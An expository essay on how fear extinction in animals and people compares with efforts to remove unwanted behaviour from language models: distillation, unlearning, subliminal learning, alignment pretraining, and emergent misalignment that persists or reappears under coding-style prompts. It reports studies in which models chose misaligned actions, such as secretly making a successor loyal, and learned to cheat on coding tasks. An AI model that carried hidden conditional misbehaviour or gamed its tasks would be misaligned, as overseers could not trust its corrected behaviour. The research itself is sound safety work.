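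Two further studies estimated how much contact adds. Ritter treated children who were afraid of snakes in two 35-minute sessions. Watching alone removed the fear in 53% of them, and watching with guided participation did so in 80%. Blanchard gave some people only a demonstration, others a demonstration and information about snakes, and others both of these and guided contact. By his estimate, demonstration accounted for about 60% of the change in behaviour and 80% of the change in fear and attitudes. Contact accounted for the rest, and information for none. But nobody in his study had contact or information without a demonstration, so the figures show only what each added to watching, not how well either works alone.

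There is also evidence that watching can prevent relapse. In *Other people as means to a safe end* (2013), people who watched someone else experience the feared cue safely lost more of their fear than people who had ordinary extinction, and the fear did not return. Another person's presence alone did not have this effect. That makes it less likely that Peter improved only because he had company, although his beloved Dr. S. seems to have helped without setting an example. The review *Watch and Learn* cites a later experiment in which watching and direct extinction together reduced fear more than either alone.

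### A well-behaved model as the example

A developer can give a language model examples to follow by collecting prompts that evoke the bad response and having a model that doesn't have that response answer them. The developer can then use these answers in two ways.

One way to use demonstrations is to put a few in the prompt, ahead of the user's question. Good examples make similar answers more likely. The weights don't change, so the old response is as likely as before in a new conversation without the examples. Bandura describes a similar effect in cats that Jules Masserman had made afraid to eat. Some ate after watching a fearless cagemate, but a few stopped again when Masserman took the cagemate away.

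The other is to fine-tune the model on the answers, which changes its weights, so the effect lasts beyond the conversation. A developer can also combine the two by using a prompt to get good answers and then training the model on those answers without the prompt.

Distillation is a more informative form of this training. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the student model one correct token at each position, whereas distillation gives it the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. If the teacher would begin a reply with "Sure" 60% of the time, "Yes" 30% and "No" 10%, a single written reply shows only one of these words, but distillation trains the student towards all three probabilities. The loss is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the teacher's distribution as the reference.

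### Copying into a fresh student

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that imitating a perfect example does not remove an ability from a model that already has it. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted ability. The teacher, which the model then learned to imitate, had the same design but had trained only on the English.

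The researchers trained the bilingual model to copy the teacher until the two gave almost the same probabilities in both languages. Judging by its output, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the teacher. A student that started from random weights and copied the same teacher learned Korean at about the teacher's pace. The same thing happened with models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

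This is likely because the bilingual model only had to change enough to keep its Korean out of the output. The fresh student started with no Korean and learned none from the teacher's output.

A developer who had such a clean teacher would not need the student. Lee and colleagues instead made imperfect teachers by suppressing the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning methods, then distilled each one into a fresh student. The teachers still held the ability internally, but the students learned only from their outputs. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. How well a student resisted relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. In the arithmetic test, one teacher scored 80% on the sums to keep and 1.3% on those to lose. Another scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student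 relearned the unwanted sums more easily.

Training a fresh student costs nearly as much as starting again. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damage a copy of the suppressed model instead of discarding its weights altogether:

θ(start) = (1 − α) × θ(suppressed) + α × β × N

Here N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each starting weight is 40% of its old value plus 6% of a random one. Distillation then repairs the copy until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once. With a larger α, the removed material takes longer to relearn, but the repair also takes longer.

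At its strongest, this method matched the resistance of full retraining with 60–80% of the computing, which is still a lot for a leading model. The bigger saving may be in sorting the data, because developers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires them to check all of it. Many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, so suppressing a behaviour first would add little to their costs.

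The results were less impressive on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues used the method to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking from Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights. The method made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by 4.88%, and some rival methods balanced these two effects about as well. The researchers blame too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in the original training.

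It is also unclear how much this would help with a bad habit, as opposed to an ability such as speaking Korean. A fresh student can at best be as hard to corrupt as a model that never had the habit. In the case of emergent misalignment, such a model is not very hard to corrupt, since a short round of fine-tuning on insecure code was enough to misalign GPT-4o.

### Traits that pass through numbers

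Vincent caught his fear from a visibly upset child, but a model can pick up a trait from examples that show no visible sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. Misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

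This is a danger for anyone who treats a model with another model's answers, because checking that the answers look harmless isn't enough. But Cloud's team did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. A fresh student with random weights should therefore be fairly safe from it, while a partly damaged copy of the teacher may be less safe.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found further limits in openly available models. They varied the rank used in low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen matrix of weights W₀:

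W = W₀ + s × B × A

The rank is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and s is a scaling constant. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, a love of cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and a love of eagles, owls or wolves at rank 64 in the main comparison. The effect was weaker at both lower and higher ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A love of dolphins did not pass at any rank.

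The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The table shows how often students trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves, with the training prompts in rows and the test prompts in columns.

| Trained with | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with none | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
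| No system prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The system prompt affects how often the model mentions wolves, so only figures in the same column can be compared fairly. In every column, the student trained with that column's prompt mentions wolves most often. When the researchers switched off the added weights only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect went away. A developer who tested such a student under a different system prompt might well miss the trait.

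Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of low-rank adaptation. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, but the original team found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Until someone tests those models in the same way, relying on full fine-tuning to prevent subliminal learning would be rash. Choosing a teacher without the unwanted trait is safer than trying to filter the trait out of the answers of a teacher that has it.

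Emergent misalignment can arise without subliminal learning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written for a question-and-answer website, so no teacher model could have passed anything on. The models still became broadly misaligned, more so when trained on downvoted answers.

### When talk helps a frightened person

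Jean learned to talk about rabbits but stayed afraid of them, and Jones concluded that many hours of practice with words and pictures might do little to reduce the fear itself. Later studies found talk somewhat more effective.

In *Watch and Learn*, children aged seven to nine learned a fear by watching others. Being told that the thing they feared was safe reduced the fear as much as watching someone respond to it calmly. These children were older than Jean, and their fears were new and probably mild. However, in *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling*, written facts did not prevent children from learning a fear from others, but seeing someone respond positively beforehand did.

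Even when verbal instructions help reduce fear, the effect may not last. In *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020) gave people instructions before extinction began. Their fear faded faster during the session, but the instructions made hardly any difference to how much of it returned 24 hours later.

### Documents about how AI behaves

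Descriptions seem to have a much larger effect on language models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. These documents included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction.

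The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to it. They had written documents matching the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
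| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful option and explains why it rejects that option, so the model also learns something about the temptation. A model trained on little text about AI lacks that information.

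The benefit persisted after the usual later rounds of fine-tuning. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

Developers can also get most of the benefit without starting from scratch. Tice and colleagues took a model that had finished its main training and trained it on another billion tokens, half from the good documents and half from earlier material. After the later fine-tuning, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. The models trained on good documents lost an average of two to four percentage points across seven tests of ability.

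Jean's talk about rabbits and her fear of them were different kinds of response. Practising the talk did not reduce the fear, because it gave her no physical experience of a live rabbit being harmless. A language model produces text both to describe conduct and to act, and it uses the same weights for both. Training it on a story about an honest AI can therefore change the answers it gives when a prompt casts it as an AI.

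However, the models in this study only chose between two written options in a described situation. This was closer to talking with Jean than to putting the rabbit on the floor. Jean would probably have answered correctly if asked whether to stroke a rabbit, since she pretended that she already had. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic tests in which they would carry out a task with tools. Training on the good documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on narrow bad examples.

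## What stays in the model after the behaviour stops

After extinction, a rat's fear of a tone that once predicted a shock can return after a delay or in another chamber. The rat has had no new training that the tone predicts a shock, so psychologists think the old memory usually survives extinction.

In models, researchers often look for such a remnant by measuring savings:

savings = 1 − (relearning time / first learning time)

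A model that needed 1,000 steps to learn a response and 50 to relearn it has savings of 0.95. A negative figure means relearning took longer than learning. "Time" here is the number of steps until the response reaches a fixed level, such as appearing in 90% of answers, so savings depend partly on the level chosen.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yilin Luo and colleagues, November 2026) tracks a response and its internal basis separately through fine-tuning. Luo's team used an artificial language so that they would know every rule the model had to learn.

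Each string in the language starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four levels the string has 16 symbols. The model receives only this final string. Each symbol has six possible pairs, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the string to the original symbol.

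The researchers trained a network with 12.6 million weights to predict the next symbol, using 128 million of the 11 trillion strings that the grammar allows, so it had to learn the rules instead of memorising strings. Then they fine-tuned it on strings that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. This left the deleted rules out of the training data, much as fine-tuning only on good answers leaves out bad ones, but didn't penalise the model for using them.

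They tracked three things:

- **Output.** They had the model write strings and counted how many of the pairs came from deleted rules. Before fine-tuning it was about half.
- **Internal representation.** They took a string that followed the kept rules, swapped one pair for a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal numbers for the two strings. An overlap near 1 means that the model still treats the pairs as equivalent.
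- **Prediction.** They gave the model a context that contained deleted rules and measured how well it predicted a continuation that followed the kept ones.

The last two are more like understanding a word than saying it. People can stop using a slang word and still understand it when someone else uses it.

The deleted rules soon almost vanished from the model's output, starting with the lowest level, which governs neighbouring symbols. Each higher level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below, so the top level took about five times as long as the lowest. Luo and colleagues think higher levels took longer because their rules have less influence on any single next symbol and so produce a weaker gradient, though they acknowledge that this argument holds strictly only for the lowest level.

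Meanwhile the overlap stayed near 1, and the model still used deleted rules in the context to predict what came next. Both declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

### Push and drift

To explain why the two disappear at such different speeds, Luo and colleagues propose that the gradient steadily pushes the deleted rules out of the output but neither removes nor preserves the model's representation of them. The representation wears away through noise. Each batch of training examples is a random sample, so each step also moves the weights in a partly random direction, and these small errors accumulate.

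The learning rate offers a way to test this. The researchers used Adam, a common training method that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, however large the gradient is. The distance a weight travels grows in proportion to the number of steps if they all point the same way, but only with the square root of that number if their directions are random, because the steps partly cancel.

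| | Steady push | Random drift |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after t steps | η × t | η × √t |
| Steps needed to cover a distance d | d / η | (d / η)² |
| Effect of tripling η | 3 times fewer steps | 9 times fewer steps |

Across three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, the output followed the first pattern and the representation followed the second.

Developers often choose a low learning rate to protect a model's other abilities. With a learning rate ten times lower, the behaviour takes about ten times as many steps to disappear, but the representation behind it takes about a hundred times as many. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate is therefore especially likely to stop a response while leaving the underlying representation intact.

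In another test, the researchers changed the loss so that it ignored any symbol whose score had already fallen far below the highest. The use of deleted rules then stabilized at a low level, but the representation faded along the same curve as before. Continued pressure against the deleted rules therefore can't have caused the fading.

Weight decay did speed up the loss. This is a routine setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

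θ(new) = (1 − η × λ) × θ(old)

Weight decay of strength λ would by itself bring the weights close to zero in roughly 1 / (η × λ) steps, where η is the learning rate. That is 100,000 steps if η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. When this was shorter than the time the drift needed, the representation disappeared sooner, but the behaviour stopped at the same speed.

Pulling the weights strongly enough towards their pre-fine-tuning values preserved the representation of the deleted rules for the whole run, although the model still stopped using them. The penalties that keep a model close to its reference model may preserve a similar trace.

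### Relearning the rules, and relearning French

The researchers measured relearning by retraining the network on the full grammar from various points in its fine-tuning, until deleted rules made up 45% of its output at each level. For comparison, they trained a network from random weights.

After the behaviour had stopped but before the representation had faded, the fine-tuned network relearned the top three of the four levels faster than the random network learned them, with the largest advantage at the top level. After the representation had faded, the fine-tuned network was faster only at the top level and slower at the other three. It was slower at the lowest level both before and after the fading, because a random network learns those rules almost at once and the fine-tuned network first had to undo the suppression.

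Relearning also began to slow while the representation was still intact, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. Low savings in relearning are therefore weak evidence of erasure, since training may only have made the response even less likely. The relearning test used a single run, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

The pattern also appeared in ordinary language. The researchers trained a model with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal handling of French broke down only after about step 100, when it became less able to tell French sentences from the same words in shuffled order.

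They then trained the model on both languages again. It recovered its French almost immediately when this retraining started from step 100, but from step 1,000 onwards it needed nearly as long as a model that had only seen English. Those 1,000 steps are 1% of the original training, so the trace faded fairly quickly in this small model. English and Turkish, which have less in common than English and French, showed the same gap between output and representation.

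It is less clear how far this carries over to larger models. When the researchers fine-tuned two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use a single style of indentation or text formatting, they found the two speeds only in some cases. But corrective fine-tuning is often short. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on insecure code took 43 steps, and a correction of similar length would probably end after the output had changed but before much else had.

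### The toxic vectors that stayed

Evidence that fine-tuning can leave its target in place goes back at least to 2024. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Andrew Lee (not the Lee of the Korean experiments), Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO, the contrastive method that trains on pairs, makes a model less abusive. They used GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 355 million weights.

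Each layer of such a model contains thousands of units. An active unit adds its own fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal state, which makes some words more likely. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the internal state and looked for vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the internal state made the output less toxic, so the vectors helped cause the toxicity.

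DPO then reduced the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and every set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic vectors were still there. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes had together moved the model's internal state away from the conditions that activate those vectors. They could bring the toxic output back by making the vectors easier to activate.

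Their explanation turned out to be incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, examined GPT-2 and three newer models. In each original model, the researchers set only the toxic units to the activity they had after DPO. If reduced activity in these units were the main cause of the improvement, this change should have reproduced most of it. It reproduced between 2.5% and 24%, depending on the model.

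The rest came from small shifts across all the units in those layers. Slightly more than half of the units moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it. Copying only the shifts that reduced toxicity worked better than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and slightly worse in Llama and Gemma.

The original observation still holds after the correction, since Yang and colleagues also found that DPO barely changed these vectors. But nearly identical weights don't show by themselves that a response is easy to recover. Tiny changes were enough to halve the toxicity, so they might also do lasting damage to whatever produced it. Retraining the model tests more directly whether the response is easy to recover.

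### How quickly a lost response comes back

The fastest recovery was in a very small network, with about 810,000 weights. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) taught the network to complete a sentence with a secret number, edited one part of the network to suppress the number, and then trained it on the number again. They counted the training steps until the network gave the number a probability above 90%.

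| Edited part | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|
| Value matrices, which carry information between positions in the text | 1 |
| Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately | 3 |
| Both | 3 |
| Embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input | 2 |
| None | 2 |

In the last row, the unedited network took two steps by the same count, so the test can hardly distinguish a suppressed secret from one that nobody had suppressed. The researchers also didn't run the test on a network that had never learned the secret, and such a network may easily learn a short number. Fifty steps of training on ordinary background text without the secret did not bring it back.

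Their results with probes are stronger evidence. In a similar network with nine secrets, they trained a probe to tell memorised passages from others and tested it on a passage it had not seen. After a weight edit cut the probability of the secrets from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, the best probe was still right every time. Training the network to imitate a clean one suppressed the secrets just as well, but the probe was still right 92% of the time, compared with at most 66% on the clean network. This agrees with the experiments where a bilingual model imitated an English-only teacher and still relearned Korean quickly.

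Retraining on the secret gives the model the answer. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They started with a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it forget ten of the authors and then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first asked about the forgotten authors by name, including their birthplaces and occupations. The second asked for the full names of *other* authors, in the same wording as the questions the model had been trained to forget.

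The second set restored the forgotten names far more readily than the first, even though it contained none of them. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none of the names, while the second restored names within a few steps.

Each answer consisted of a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Unlearning had reduced the probability of the stock phrase more than that of the name, so the model had mainly forgotten how to begin the answer. Training on other authors restored the stock phrase, and the model then completed it with the old name.

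Earlier researchers had thought that training on related text revived forgotten material because of its subject. When Yoon and colleagues repeated some of those experiments with the same number of training steps for every set of text, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. In one case, "lorem ipsum" filler revived forgotten answers about Harry Potter about as well as passages about Harry Potter did. They also found that safety training such as DPO was much easier to reverse in this way than methods designed for unlearning, which suggests that contrastive fine-tuning is a poor way to erase what a model has learned.

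Abilities that developers want to keep can disappear and return in the same way. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained two copies of the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The first copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. Twenty steps of training on everyday instructions, at a high learning rate, cut the first copy's score to 59.3% but did not harm the second.

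One step of further training on reasoning raised the first copy to 84.7%, and five steps closed 98% of the gap between the copies. Those steps might have taught it some mathematics, so Sheikh also trained it on chat answers that had the format of reasoning but almost no mathematics. Twenty steps of this also closed 98% of the gap. The first copy evidently still had the ability but no longer used it properly.

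### Bad advice, good advice, bad advice

If a correction only suppresses misbehaviour, a second round of bad examples should bring it back. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this on emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*. They collected 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and fine-tuned the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. At regular intervals they asked it the eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, 50 times each.

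The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned. Just 40 safe examples then removed most of the bad behaviour, and the model kept behaving well when the risky advice returned. The correction seemed to have made the model immune to that advice.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened them to match, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, and the correction lost most of its apparent speed. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They don't explain how length could have made the model immune, but the result is a good reason to match good and bad examples for length before drawing conclusions about what a correction did.

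The cycles also don't show whether a trace of the bad behaviour remained after training on good advice. Bad advice misaligned the model twice, but it would also misalign a model with no such history. If a trace remained, the second round should work faster than the first, an effect called savings, which Rao and colleagues did not report.

### What removes the rest

The simplest way to remove what remains is to keep training. Luo's results suggest that the trace eventually fades, and that a higher learning rate or weight decay speeds this up. But continued training can also erode anything else missing from the fine-tuning data. In the artificial grammar, only the deleted rules were missing, but a general-purpose model could also lose languages and subjects that nobody wanted to remove. The developer could include examples of everything worth keeping, but the more there is to protect, the closer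 this comes to training the model again.

Varying the wording takes much less compute. Before unlearning, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o write many versions of the questions about the authors the model was meant to forget. Forgetting one stock phrase was then no longer enough to meet the training objective. After 50 steps of unlearning with the varied questions, retraining on other authors' names no longer brought back the forgotten names.

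Unlearning with varied wording also did less damage to what the model was supposed to remember. When the model was asked about authors it should still have known, its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 after unlearning without varied wording. The researchers tested the method mainly against the kind of retraining that had inspired it, so it may not protect against other kinds.

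A more direct approach is to edit the places where the knowledge is. Most methods of this kind change the middle layers and ignore the embeddings, although the embedding of a word like "Hogwarts" already carries a good deal of information about Harry Potter. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, remove that information in three stages:

1. They break the embeddings down into features, each shared by a small group of tokens.
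2. They pick out the features that belong mainly to words from text about the unwanted subject, and have a language model check the choice.
3. They subtract those features from the embeddings of the words concerned.

The last stage changes the embedding e of each affected token to

e(new) = e(old) − δ × Σ yᵢ zᵢ

where the sum runs over the unwanted features, zᵢ is a feature, yᵢ is how much of it the token's embedding contains, and δ sets the strength. With δ at 1, the edit removes exactly the part of the embedding that the analysis attributes to the subject. The researchers often found a larger value more effective.

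They tested this on 18 subjects, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. When they combined it with edits to the middle layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the model scored 29% on the unwanted subject. After they retrained it on a few paragraphs about that subject, it scored 35%, compared with 70–76% for earlier methods. These scores are averages across subjects, so the model may have recovered more on some than on others.

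Most of the unintended damage was to knowledge of similar subjects, such as other fantasy novels. The edited model scored 76% on these, while a model with random noise added to the same embeddings scored 91%. For each subject, the edits changed the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary, and the model's writing got worse mainly in text that used words exclusive to the subject. This makes the method promising for removing facts, but it seems less suited to a bad habit like emergent misalignment, which appears in answers to all sorts of questions and has no vocabulary of its own.

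Rupa and Andy instead tried to remove the internal signal that their probe detected. After editing the small network's weights, they removed 30 directions from its internal state at every layer. The best probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 66%, but the network became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity was 1.4 before any edit, 1.9 after the weight edit, and 8.7 after the directions were removed.

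Their main method is gentler, training the model while penalising only the one direction at each layer that the probe reads. In a model with 70 million weights, it suppressed the memorised passages with a modest rise in perplexity, about 13%. A new probe at the deepest layer then got every case wrong. The information was all still there, because swapping the probe's two labels would make it always right. Only accuracy near 50% would suggest that this kind of probe has nothing left to read. A version that constrained the average over all positions lowered a simple probe's accuracy to about 55% in the middle layers, though more flexible probes still reached 79% and the last layer remained easy to read.

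### Trace or general ability

A model may also relearn a response quickly because it is capable and learns most things quickly, even if it kept nothing of the original response. The usual formula for savings doesn't rule this out, because the first learning time may date from when the model knew much less. In Luo's bilingual experiment, even the model that had only seen English learned French faster than a network with random weights. It had no French to recover, but learning English had taught it a lot that was useful for French.

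The right comparison is therefore with an equally able model that never had the response:

savings against the control = 1 − (relearning time / control's learning time)

The model first needed 1,000 steps to learn the behaviour and now relearns it in 50, which gives apparent savings of 0.95. If the control needs 60 steps, the savings relative to the control are only 0.17, and nearly all of the apparent savings came from general ability. If the control needs 500 steps, they are 0.90, and the model has probably kept much of what it learned.

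Luo's English-only model was a control of this kind. At step 100, the fine-tuned model recovered its French much faster than the control learned it, so it had kept something specific to French. From step 1,000 onwards, this advantage had almost gone. The objection therefore holds for some models but not others, and we can't find out which by counting relearning steps without a control.

For emergent misalignment, the control would be a copy of the model saved before it was trained on insecure code. The control should go through the same corrective fine-tuning as the misaligned model, because that fine-tuning could itself make a model slower to become misaligned. The experimenter would then train both models on the insecure code and compare how soon each becomes misaligned. Even the control may become misaligned within a few dozen steps, so the experimenter would have to check both models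 every step or two and repeat the experiment several times.

If the two models take equally long to relearn the behaviour, the treated model may still have a trace of it, because deep suppression can slow relearning enough to hide the trace. Yoon's experiment suggests avoiding this problem by fine-tuning both models only on harmless answers in the same format as the insecure code. If only the treated model began to misbehave again, general ability couldn't explain it, since this fine-tuning would contain no bad answers to learn from.

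## How far the change carries: other settings and related responses

An old response can return when the learner is trained again, as in relearning tests, but sometimes a change of setting is enough. Peter's improvement spread unevenly to his other fears, which only partly answered Watson's question of whether removing one fear also removes others like it. Developers need to know whether a corrected model still behaves well when the prompts look different, and whether correcting one bad habit affects the others.

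### Trained in one room, treated in another

Psychologists study renewal by moving animals between chambers with different floors, walls and smells. They name each experiment after the chambers used for training, extinction and testing, in that order. In an ABA experiment, a rat learns to fear a tone in chamber A, goes through extinction in B and hears the tone again in A. In ABC, the test takes place in a third chamber. In AAB, training and extinction both take place in A, and the test takes place in B.

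Paskewitz and colleagues report that fear usually returns more strongly in ABA and ABC experiments than in AAB ones, where it sometimes doesn't return at all. Their account, in which the animal learns about both the tone and the chamber, can explain why. Suppose that after training the tone predicts 0.8 of a shock, chamber A predicts 0.2, and B and C predict nothing. If we ignore the pauses between tones, extinction lowers the predictions of the tone and the extinction chamber by equal amounts until they add up to zero. Fear at the test is then the tone's prediction plus the test chamber's.

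| Design | Tone after extinction | Treatment chamber after extinction | Fear at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| ABC | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |
| AAB | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |

Chamber A is a little frightening, so extinction there starts from a total of 1 and the tone loses 0.5. In B the total is 0.8, and the tone loses 0.4. The rat therefore unlearns more of its fear of the tone if extinction happens where the fear began. Paskewitz and colleagues suggest that exposure therapy may also work better in surroundings like those where the patient acquired the fear.

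The evidence for this advice is mixed. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* supports it, though with rewards instead of shocks. Twelve rats that had learned and unlearned a response in the same chamber responded less when the experimenters moved them to a new one (the AAB design). But in *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, where rats had learned to cross a chamber to avoid something unpleasant, the place of treatment made no clear difference. The rats crossed 4.3 times on average outside the extinction setting and 3.2 times inside it, and this gap was about as large in AAB as in the other two designs.

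Renewal is also easy to miss. *Enhanced Discriminative Fear Learning of Phobia-Irrelevant Stimuli in Spider-Fearful Individuals* found none in an ABA experiment in virtual reality, perhaps because the test came soon after the treatment. Whether renewal appears can also depend on the measure. In *Beyond Extinction*, Leer, Haesen and Vervliet (2018) gave people repeated exposure to the shock itself. A change of setting then no longer brought back their stronger startle at the feared picture, but it still brought back their expectation of a shock.

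### Treating in several rooms

If extinction teaches an animal that a tone is safe in only one chamber, extinction in several chambers should help. Hammerman, Penna and colleagues tested this on mice in *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating* (2026). The mice learned to fear a tone in chamber A, then heard it twelve times a day for three days without a shock. One group had all three sessions in chamber B, and the other had one each in B, C and D.

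By the third session, the mice treated in several chambers froze less than those treated in one. Two days later, they also froze less in two unfamiliar chambers. Back in chamber A, however, both groups froze equally, and three reminder shocks revived the fear equally in both.

The advantage in new chambers was gone after 30 days, partly because the other mice had improved. The test on day two had exposed those mice to the tone in two new chambers without a shock, so the test itself may have acted as a varied treatment. In a further experiment, the researchers held the early test in the familiar chamber B instead. The mice treated in several chambers froze less across the early and late tests, and their fear did not recover over the month.

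Mice that had explored the chambers beforehand also improved, so novelty was not the reason for the benefit. The benefit depended on the upper part of the hippocampus, a brain region that helps animals tell places apart. When the researchers silenced that part during the second session, treatment in several chambers lost its advantage over treatment in one chamber, which worked as before. *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* describes a similar benefit in a computer simulation, where spreading the same total amount of extinction over four settings led to less fear in a new one.

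### A coding prompt instead of a room

For a language model, the closest equivalent of a room is everything in the prompt except the question, such as the format, the subject and any standing instruction. If a model learned bad behaviour from insecure code, and developers both correct and test it with ordinary chat, they are running something like an ABB experiment, which can't reveal renewal. Such a test can miss conditional misalignment, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the data the model learned it from.

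Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. They asked each model the eight usual questions, on topics such as boredom and making money, then repeated them with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. After 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no bad answers without the system prompt. With it, 0.41% of the answers were bad, about ten times the rate without it.

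The remaining 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400, since the researchers trained three copies and sampled 100 answers per question from each. In the original team's work, before any correction, coding-style prompts had raised GPT-4o's rate of bad answers from 20% to 65%, so the chat examples seem to have removed nearly all of the problem in both settings. These remaining bad answers are unlikely to be pure chance, though, because the original GPT-4o gave none under the coding prompt, and the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 and after training on a different collection of chat.

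More of the unwanted behaviour may remain in more realistic cases. Dubiński and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned as a result. Further training on chat-like prompts removed the bad behaviour from chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model used tools to carry out tasks.

### Mixing is not the same as correcting

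Developers can also try to prevent misalignment by mixing harmless examples into the bad ones, so that the model learns from both in a single round of training. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with the same insecure code and the same kind of chat. The table compares GPT-4o trained on the mixture with GPT-4o trained on the two sets in sequence.

| Training | Bad answers to plain questions | Bad answers under the coding prompt |
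|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Almost none | 0.41% |
| One set, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| One set, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

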